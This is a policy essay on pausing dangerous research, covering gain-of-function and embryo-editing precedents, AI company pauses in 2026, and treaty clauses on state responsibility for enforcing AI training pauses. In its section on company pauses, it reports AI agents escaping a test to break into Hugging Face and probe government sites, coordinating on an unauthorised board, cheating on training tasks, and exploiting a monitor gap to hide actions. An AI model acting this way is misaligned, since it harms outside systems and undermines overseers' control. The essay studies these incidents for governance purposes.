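On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump returned to a general halt with an executive order suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in ways that could seriously affect society. The suspension was to last until the White House issued a new policy, due within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. Grantees who broke the rules could lose their funding and be barred from further grants for up to five years.

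NIH told its grantees to identify affected projects by the end of June, and Nature reported in July that the agency was suspending dozens of studies. The government missed its early September 2025 deadline for the new policy, so researchers had to stop work without knowing the terms for restarting it. The order also called for a separate plan to control research without federal funding, because the threat of losing a grant has little effect on researchers who don't have one.

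### Heritable genome editing: a scientist who went ahead

If a human embryo's DNA is edited, the person who develops from it can pass the edit to their children. In 2015, after a gene-editing tool called CRISPR had made such edits much easier, several groups of scientists, one of which included Berg, called for a halt to the use of edited embryos in pregnancies. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with this until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

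In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited this use of edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Official investigators said he had raised his own money, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval, so neither a funder nor his university had stopped him.

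Professional disapproval did not stop him either. Several scientists in the United States had known of his plans. The Associated Press later reported that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and told him privately that he disapproved, but remained an adviser. He's university dismissed him after the announcement. The prospect of scientific fame for being the first to do it may have motivated him.

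A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because implanting an edited embryo was not yet a specific crime in China. The legislature made it one the following year, and since March 2021 offenders have faced up to seven years in prison.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg again, proposed that governments pledge not to allow heritable gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They asked for national promises instead of a treaty, and no general moratorium followed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was researching embryo editing and had looked at countries where it might be legal. The company said it would not try to create a child unless the research showed the method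 was safe.

### AI: a letter nobody answered and a promise withdrawn

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an appeal similar to the 1974 letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and said governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

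No major AI company announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so for a while the company may have been doing roughly what the signatories asked, though it had not agreed to. Musk announced an AI company, xAI, in July. Berg and his colleagues had asked fellow scientists to postpone their own experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signatories did not run a large AI laboratory. The people who did were under pressure from investors and competitors.

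A few companies also made conditional promises to pause. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, welcomed the new policy's emphasis on public risk reports. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company talks itself into one small concession after another, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the earlier promise. Such a policy binds a company's staff only until the company changes it, which it is most likely to do when stopping becomes expensive.

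### The company pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some work that summer after their models attacked real computers. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the attack among the reasons for the pause it disclosed on 18 August, along with early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be exceptionally dangerous in cyberattacks.

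After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. This happened because an outside tester had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Then in August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and the company had relied too heavily on one layer of defence.

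OpenAI paused work again in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. It decided to widen the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

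The most recent pause began with an announcement on 30 November by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said the company was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as people intend). No incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

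| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who decided on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; some research use of advanced models with tools | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks for the models meant for release; longer for other work | OpenAI, task by task |
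| Anthropic, July and August | Cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training; internal tests stopped only briefly | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Security tests by teams of AI agents | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Safety and security work | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |

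OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which is correct only if counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single training run. The pause lasted about six days if counted from 25 September, when OpenAI decided to pause training more widely. OpenAI also said that it had resumed "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, which suggests that service to customers had never stopped.

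OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests during the August pause, though its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. On another occasion, after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a model designed to work for very long periods. It restored access once it had added tests and safeguards.

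### What a company can enforce on itself

The companies could stop their own systems quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut off the riskiest uses of its models at once and then reviewed them individually. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it covers. A government inspector could hardly act as fast without being based inside the company.

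The companies also set conditions for restarting. In September OpenAI said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried again to break its own defences. Its agents then found weaknesses in almost every service it had left connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company patched the software and resumed training with the internet blocked, but refused to resume training the model that had got out. These steps suggest that it took the pause seriously, although the account of the tests comes from OpenAI.

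Company rules depend on staff who have other work to finish. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month in April 2026, after finding that models were learning to cheat on some of them, and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. Yet Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for too long. The company had more leverage over the outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. It asked all of them to accept new security practices, and it can refuse access to any that do not.

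The companies themselves decided whether to restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review such decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It cites the fact that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model, as evidence that the system works. That is reasonable evidence of restraint, but the committee belongs to the same organisation and has no duty to the public comparable to a regulator's. Outside evaluators have had a limited view. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, The Straits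 Times reports.

The November delay is even harder to check. The blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. According to the blog, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk is some reason to believe that Anthropic moved the date, but the law does not oblige the company to wait any longer.

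Anthropic has adopted another short pause as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will not use that model for research into making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which kind of research a project is. The objection is fair, since a better method for training a model to follow instructions could easily count as both.

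### Money and reputation in the AI race

NIH could enforce a pause because it paid for the experiments and could do without any one of them. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly gain when the models improve. But Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day it announced its delay, eleven days after its stock market debut. This is weak evidence that investors approve of caution, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

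Reputation puts some pressure on AI companies, especially in hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Similar pressure kept biologists to the pause in 1974, because a small number of skilled people can choose whom they work with. But a rival can copy a practice that attracts staff without giving up much, while it could lose the lead by stopping its most important training run. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

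OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries". OpenAI has since proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but has not said how anyone would enforce them.

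In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that disclosure alone would do much. He expects that a company could satisfy the letter of a reporting rule without becoming safer, and says outside evaluators do not have the full access that the laboratories promised. He also quotes Dario Amodei's concession that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve with them. Such a law would bind Anthropic and its American competitors, but it would leave the regulation of Chinese laboratories to their own government.

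## What it means for a state to be responsible for enforcement

Only states would join an AI treaty, so if a company secretly trained a forbidden model, the other parties would want to know whether its government had broken the treaty. By default, a government is not responsible for what a private company does, though it may be responsible for failing to stop it. A treaty can set a stricter rule if its drafters state it clearly.

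The default rules come from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002). Courts have since treated many of them as a statement of existing law.

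Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. Failing to act counts as conduct. Nobody has to prove that the state meant harm or caused damage, unless the obligation requires it.

### When a company's act becomes the state's

Article 4 treats anything a state's organs do in an official capacity as an act of the state. These organs include ministries, legislatures, courts and local authorities. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so if it skipped a test that the treaty required, the failure would be attributed to Britain. A judge who lifted a pause order would also be acting for the state, and the government could not excuse itself by citing its constitution.

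The US government could not excuse a breach of the treaty by blaming a state such as Texas. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ordered the United States to do all it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen held in Arizona. The judges noted that the state's governor had to respect the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and the ICJ later held the United States responsible.

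Under Article 5, private bodies also act for the state when they exercise public powers given to them by national law. If a railway company has its own police, for example, their arrests are acts of the state but its ticket sales are not. Scholefield and colleagues propose using private auditors. If the law let one of them clear a model for further training, its decisions would probably count as the state's. A firm that only advised officials would probably not be covered.

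Under Article 8, a company acts for the state when it follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. The test is demanding. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A laboratory's training run would therefore be an act of the state if a ministry ordered it, but not if the state only provided grants and cheap electricity.

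State ownership is not enough to make a company's conduct attributable to the state either. A tribunal hearing American claims against Iran declined to attribute the national oil company's seizure of property to the government because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. So a Chinese laboratory with state shareholders could be in the same legal position as an American one without them, even if one government had much more influence over its laboratory than the other.

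A state can also become responsible for a private act after it has begun. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and decided that it should continue, and the ICJ held that this made it an act of the Iranian state. Under the general rule in Article 11, a state becomes responsible in this way if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. A president's praise for a forbidden model would not be enough, but a government that seized the model for its army to use might well meet the test.

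AI agents complicate attribution because the commission's commentary assumes that a human being acts, or fails to act, on the state's behalf. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a new reading of the articles that makes a state responsible for the agents it deploys without making those agents legal persons. The proposal does not cover private companies' agents, which matter for a pause because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to. A treaty that forbade training runs "by any person" might not clearly cover a run started by agents, so it would be safer to forbid the runs regardless of who or what starts them.

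### A duty to take reasonable measures

None of these rules covers an ordinary laboratory acting on its own. Its government can still be at fault, as Iran was in the first days of the embassy crisis, when it failed to protect the building. How much a government must do depends on the wording of the treaty. A clause based on due diligence could read:

> Each state party shall take all measures that can reasonably be expected of it to prevent prohibited training runs in its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

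The International Court of Justice described a state's duty to enforce rules in a 2010 judgment on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their border river. A state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor both public and private operators. A government that licensed AI developers but hired no inspectors would not meet this duty.

The fullest treatment of this responsibility is ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The opinion was unanimous, according to Freestone's *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2011). "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company may mine there only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure"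 that the company obeys the rules. The judges had to decide whether "ensure" meant that the state guaranteed the company's compliance.

A state that sponsors a seabed mining company must "do the utmost" to make the company comply, but a violation by the company does not automatically put the state in breach. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted the duty to "ensure" compliance this way because it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let it disown them all as private acts.

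Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which states "should ensure" that a dangerous model's development is paused. A court that followed the seabed opinion would probably read "should ensure" as a duty to try hard to bring about the pause. The phrase "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions" might not change that reading, since it makes the state answerable for enforcement and not for everything that companies do.

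The Seabed Disputes Chamber said that due diligence requires more care for riskier activities, and that measures that are adequate today may not be once scientists know more. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ called the standard for preventing significant harm to the climate "stringent" because the threat is so serious. It added that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate emissions by private companies. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but a tribunal that accepted the treaty drafters' view of the danger from advanced AI would have good reason to be at least as strict.

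The seabed opinion also exposes a gap in liability. If the sponsor has taken all the necessary measures and the company still causes damage that it cannot pay for, nobody has to cover the rest. The chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, consider setting up a trust fund. A small AI developer that lost control of a dangerous model could also cause more damage than it could pay for, and the losses might be larger than any fund could cover.

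Timing is a further weakness, because a state can have a duty to prevent harm yet not be in breach until the harm occurs. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ held that the killings were genocide. It found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had broken its duty to prevent it by failing to use its influence over the killers. The court said this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but that the state is in breach only if genocide then takes place.

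If that reasoning were applied to AI, a government could neglect its inspections for years without breaking its duty to prevent forbidden training runs. It would break that duty only once a company had carried out such a run, when the model would already exist.

The remedy is to add duties that a state can break by inaction alone. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, whether or not another state can show harm. In its climate opinion, the ICJ treated preparing national climate plans under the Paris Agreement as a duty of result, and making an effort to carry them out as a duty of conduct. An AI treaty could set a date by which each state must have a licensing law, a staffed inspectorate and a register of large data centres.

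Proving that a state failed in its duty would be hard, because most of the evidence of what a government knew and did is in its own files. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ would not presume that Albania was at fault just because it controlled the waters, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. An AI treaty could go further and require a state where a forbidden run took place to show what it had done to prevent the run.

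### A duty to achieve the result

Drafters who want a guarantee have to spell it out, since courts have read both "ensure" and "prevent" as duties to make an effort. A clause could read:

> Each state party guarantees that no prohibited training run will take place in its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. If such a run takes place, the state party is in breach, whatever measures it took to prevent the run.

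States may agree to this. The commission's rules apply only where a treaty has no special rule, and the commentary expressly allows a state to give a guarantee.

The argument for a guarantee rests on the size of the danger. Due diligence suits harms that a society can recover from, because there is a chance afterwards to assign legal blame and for the people responsible to do better. MIRI's commentary on its draft treaty compares the creation of a single superintelligence by a country outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, if a superintelligence were built despite a government's inspections, it would hardly matter how careful those inspections had been.

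A legal guarantee does not give a government the means to find a hidden training run. It could even discourage a government from reporting one, because reporting it would mean admitting its own breach. Under a duty of due diligence, the government could report the run, shut it down and remain in compliance. To avoid discouraging reports, a guarantee would need an exception for states that promptly disclose and stop a violation, which would make it much more like a duty of due diligence.

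In practice, states sometimes relax even duties of result. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to destroy its stockpile by April 2012, but it did not finish until July 2023. In 2011 the other parties had agreed to let the work continue, with additional reports and visits, because they could see that the United States was destroying the weapons and they had nothing to gain from a break with it.

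The guarantee makes most sense for the state's own projects, which a government can simply order to stop.

### Responsibility for all national activities

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further than either of these duties. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to admit private companies. The compromise was Article VI. Companies may operate in space, but states "bear international responsibility for national activities" there, whoever carries them out, and private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". An AI version could read:

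> Each state party bears international responsibility for national AI activities as if they were its own acts, whether public bodies or private persons carry them out. No private person may begin a training run above the threshold without the authorisation and continuing supervision of the responsible state party.

The Outer Space Treaty does not contain the words "as if they were its own acts", and space lawyers disagree about whether Article VI has that effect. Many think it makes a company's activities in space the state's own, while others think it only obliges the state to supervise them. The treaty also does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one, so an AI treaty that borrowed the language would have to define both terms.

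If private acts count as the state's own, the state is also responsible when private actors break any other rule in the treaty. For example, if a company lied in a report to an international inspectorate, its government would be treated as having lied.

A state can refuse authorisation and still fail to stop a company. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track. The company launched them from India a few weeks later anyway, and in December 2018 it paid 900,000 dollars to settle with the commission. The United States had a duty to supervise the company under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but it punished Swarm only after the satellites were in orbit. Training runs would probably be harder to supervise, because they are more common and less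 visible than rocket launches.

Governments accepted Article VI when private companies did little in space. They would be making a much larger commitment if they accepted the same rule for AI, where companies lead. The table applies the three model clauses to four situations.

| Situation | Reasonable measures | Guaranteed result | All national activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company deceives diligent inspectors and trains a forbidden model at home | No breach | Breach | Breach |
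| A government has a law but no inspectors, and a company trains a forbidden model | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A government has a law but no inspectors, and companies carry out only permitted runs | Probably no breach yet | No breach | Breach of the duty to supervise, if any run is above the threshold |
| A company trains a forbidden model in another country | Probably outside the clause | Probably outside the clause | Breach, if "national" includes companies abroad |

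The most workable combination would require each state to guarantee that its own projects comply, to legislate and inspect by set dates, and to exercise due diligence over what private companies do. This would hold governments to what they can control and still let them report a violation they had missed.

### National laws and Article I of MIRI's draft

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons rely mainly on national law to bind private people and companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits states from doing, and to back this with criminal penalties. A party may not permit prohibited activity anywhere under its control. It must also apply these penalties to its citizens abroad, help other parties with legal proceedings, and set up a national authority as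 a point of contact.

The need for such laws became obvious in March 1995, when members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent the cult had made itself, on the Tokyo underground. Japan had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and it did not pass laws specifically against making sarin until April 1995.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The article sets no deadline, and the United States, a party since 1975, did not pass a criminal law to carry out the convention until 1990.

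MIRI's draft treaty uses the same pair of verbs. Under Article I of the version published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, each party may not develop or deploy artificial superintelligence itself, and must "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". Parties also may not engage in or permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence.

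The drafters left out the words "take any necessary measures to", which makes the duty look stricter than the one on biological weapons. The closest precedents are the nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996, whose parties undertake to prohibit and prevent nuclear explosions at any place under their jurisdiction or control. Private companies do not test nuclear bombs, however, so nobody has had to decide how much that undertaking requires of a state that a company has deceived.

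"Prohibit" is easier to apply than "prevent", because a state either has a law against the activity or it doesn't. "Prevent" could mean a guarantee or a duty of conduct, which requires only that the state make a proper effort. The Genocide Convention also obliges states simply to "prevent", and the ICJ read this as a duty of conduct in the case against Serbia. Article I of MIRI's draft could reasonably be read more strictly, because it concerns a state's own territory, where its police can enter any building, whereas Serbia had to influence forces in another country. One more sentence in the article would make clear which reading is intended.

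The scope of Article I is also uncertain. "Borders" is clear enough, but "jurisdictions" might or might not include a state's companies operating abroad. Unlike the weapons conventions, the draft does not mention places under a state's control, so it might not cover a military base overseas.

### One forbidden model, three countries

Suppose a company incorporated in state A rents computing power in a data centre in state B and trains a model above the treaty's limit, which Scher and colleagues propose setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm from state C owns the chips. The company has told this firm that it is only running an existing model for customers, and none of the three governments knows about the training run.

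Nothing in this story counts as an act of a state under the default rules, because the company and the chip owner are private and no government instructed them. Whether a state is responsible therefore depends on what the treaty requires it to prevent.

If the treaty assigns duties by territory, B is responsible. Its police can enter the building and cut the power. But B's officials may not know what a foreign customer is computing, and B may be a small country that attracted the data centre by promising not to interfere. The seabed judges foresaw the same problem. They warned that mining companies would register in sponsoring states "of convenience" to escape strict rules, so they held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard. But they accepted that states might apply the precautionary approach differently according to their capabilities.

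If the treaty assigns duties by nationality, A is responsible. It can question the directors, fine the company or prosecute its staff, but it cannot send police into B without B's consent. The company may also avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in a fourth country, because international law usually gives a company the nationality of the place where it is incorporated. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, Belgium tried to bring a claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company that operated in Spain but was incorporated in Canada. The ICJ held that only Canada could bring the claim. Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention would leave another gap, because its rule on conduct abroad covers citizens but not companies.

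The law of the sea has a better model for nationality. A mining company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. A parent company in state A could not escape this rule by creating a subsidiary elsewhere.

If the treaty assigns duties by control of the hardware, C is responsible. The firm from C may be able to see how heavily its chips are being used and switch them off remotely, perhaps before B's inspectors have found the data centre. However, the usual phrase "under its jurisdiction or control" probably does not cover this case. It refers to places and activities that the state controls, and C does not control a data centre in B merely because one of its firms owns equipment there. To require C to act, drafters would have to write a separate duty about chips.

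| Connection | State that answers | What it can do | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | B | Enter the site, cut the power, seize the machines | Choose a lax state or one outside the treaty |
| Nationality | A | Order the company to stop, fine it, prosecute its staff | Use a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere |
| Control of hardware | C | Make the owner cut off the chips | Buy the chips outright, or rent them through intermediaries |

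Each rule leaves a gap on its own, but using all three together closes most of the gaps. The default law permits this, as the International Law Commission accepts that several states may be responsible for the same events, each for its own conduct and its own obligations. Under a due diligence clause, B might be in breach for failing to inspect while A and C had done all they could. Under guarantees, all three states could be in breach over one run, even if the company had deceived them equally well.

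When duties overlap, each government might wait for the others to act. Their orders could also conflict, for example if C disabled the chips while B was trying to preserve them as evidence, or if A demanded the model's parameters and B refused to release them. Other states might then seek compensation from all three for the same loss.

Space law again suggests part of an answer. When several states take part in launching a satellite, they must agree on which one will register it, and that state has jurisdiction over it in orbit. An AI treaty could name the lead state in advance and have the others step in if it fails:

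> 1. The state party in whose territory a prohibited training run takes place shall stop it and preserve the evidence.
> 2. Each state party shall forbid companies incorporated in its territory, or effectively controlled by it or its nationals, from carrying out such a run anywhere, and shall order them to stop any run it learns of.
> 3. Each state party shall require chip owners and cloud companies under its jurisdiction to retain the ability to cut off a customer, and to use it when the state orders them to.
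> 4. The state in paragraph 1 directs the response. If it has not stopped the run within 24 hours of receiving notice, the other states shall use their own powers without waiting for it.
> 5. Each state party is responsible for its own failure to meet its obligations under these paragraphs. No state may recover more than once for the same loss.

In the example, an engineer at the chip owner might notice that the workload looked like training and alert C's regulator, which would notify A and B. B would have a day to enter the data centre. If B refused, C would order the chips switched off, and A would order the company to stop and hand over any copies of the model. B would be in breach for refusing, but A and C would not be, provided they had the necessary laws and used them. The one-day limit is only an illustration, and a faster-moving danger might call for a shorter one.

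The draft would also have to treat work split between several data centres as a single run. Otherwise a company could keep each part below the limit, and no state would have a prohibited run on its territory.

If B has not joined the treaty, the first paragraph does not bind it, but A must still restrain its company and C must still ensure that the chips are cut off. If A is outside as well, only C can do anything, and it loses that power when its firm sells the chips to an owner in a non-party. To address this case, *If Anyone Builds It* would allow only parties to own or operate chips that, unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. That rule could stop new sales but would not by itself recover the chips that non-parties already had.

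## Choosing who can order a pause, and on what evidence

A state's duty to stop a project begins when someone decides that the project must stop. If a treaty forbids all training runs above a fixed limit, states make that decision when they join it. Under a conditional treaty, someone must still determine that a particular model is too dangerous, someone must order the pause, and someone must carry it out at the data centre.

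Scholefield and colleagues are unclear about who can order a pause. In their abstract, the institutes can pause development, but in their recommendations this is left to the states. Unless an institute's finding counts as an order, a minister could weigh it against jobs and exports for months while training continued. One sentence requiring the state to halt development within a day of the finding would remove the ambiguity.

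### How the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies decide

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, separates the power to find violations from the power to order a response. Its inspectors report suspected violations to the Director General, who passes the reports to a 35-state Board of Governors. The board decides most matters by majority vote, and no member has a veto. If it finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it calls on the state to comply and reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can issue binding orders.

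In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. In July 2006 the council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment work, including research and development. That was a binding order to pause the development of a technology, and Iran ignored it. Much of the delay came from Britain, France and Germany's negotiations with Iran. The board moved faster in 1993, when it referred North Korea to the council within weeks of the country's refusal to admit inspectors. But the council only called on North Korea to comply, and China could have vetoed anything stronger.

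The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a bolder rule for inspections. Any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another party's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No party used the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish and invite retaliation if the inspectors found nothing.

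A veto can also block the finding that a state broke the rules. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for several chemical attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Giving the OPCW this power got around the veto, but the penalty came four years after the attacks. An AI body working at that pace would report on models that their developers had already replaced.

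### National institutes that accept each other's findings

The design closest to current practice leaves the finding that would trigger a pause to national AI safety institutes. Each would test the models built in its own country, and the others would recognise the results. This suits the most intrusive tests, which require security clearances and access to company secrets. The joint British and American tests of 2024 showed that institutes can at least work together. A government may also find a pause easier to accept when its own scientists recommend it.

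However, those scientists work for the government. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is hard to reconcile with telling foreign governments that America's leading model has to stop. China had no official national institute in early 2025, according to Scholefield and colleagues, but five organisations together performed similar functions. One of these, the Shanghai AI Lab, also builds models.

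A government could therefore shield a company whose success it considers a national interest, without openly breaking a rule. It could keep the institute short of staff, narrow the tests, or send a worrying result back for further study. Foreign institutes would lack the access needed to contradict it.

Aviation regulators similarly normally rely on the safety certificate from the manufacturer's home country. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the second crash in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The American regulator waited until 13 March. Foreign regulators could at least keep the plane out of their airspace. A foreign institute that distrusted another country's test of an AI model could keep the model off its market, but it could not stop the training. Letting other institutes send observers to the tests and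 publish their disagreements would make a cover-up harder.

### An international agency with its own power to pause

MIRI has produced two draft agreements, each giving a different body the power to order a pause. The draft on the website for its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Under Article IV, governments would report medium-sized training runs to the agency before the runs begin. If monitoring then revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it judged that they could safely proceed. It would not need the consent of the country where the training was taking place.

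*Article III* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the agency into a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote and the article mentions no veto, so the United States or China could be outvoted. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough for an ordinary decision.

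The draft does not say which part of the agency issues a pause order. The secretariat's scientists could act within hours, but a council vote would give the developer's government time to lobby the other members. A government might also exploit the rule that a run may begin if the agency has not responded within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but only by giving notice, and if it has too many reports to read, it might miss one.

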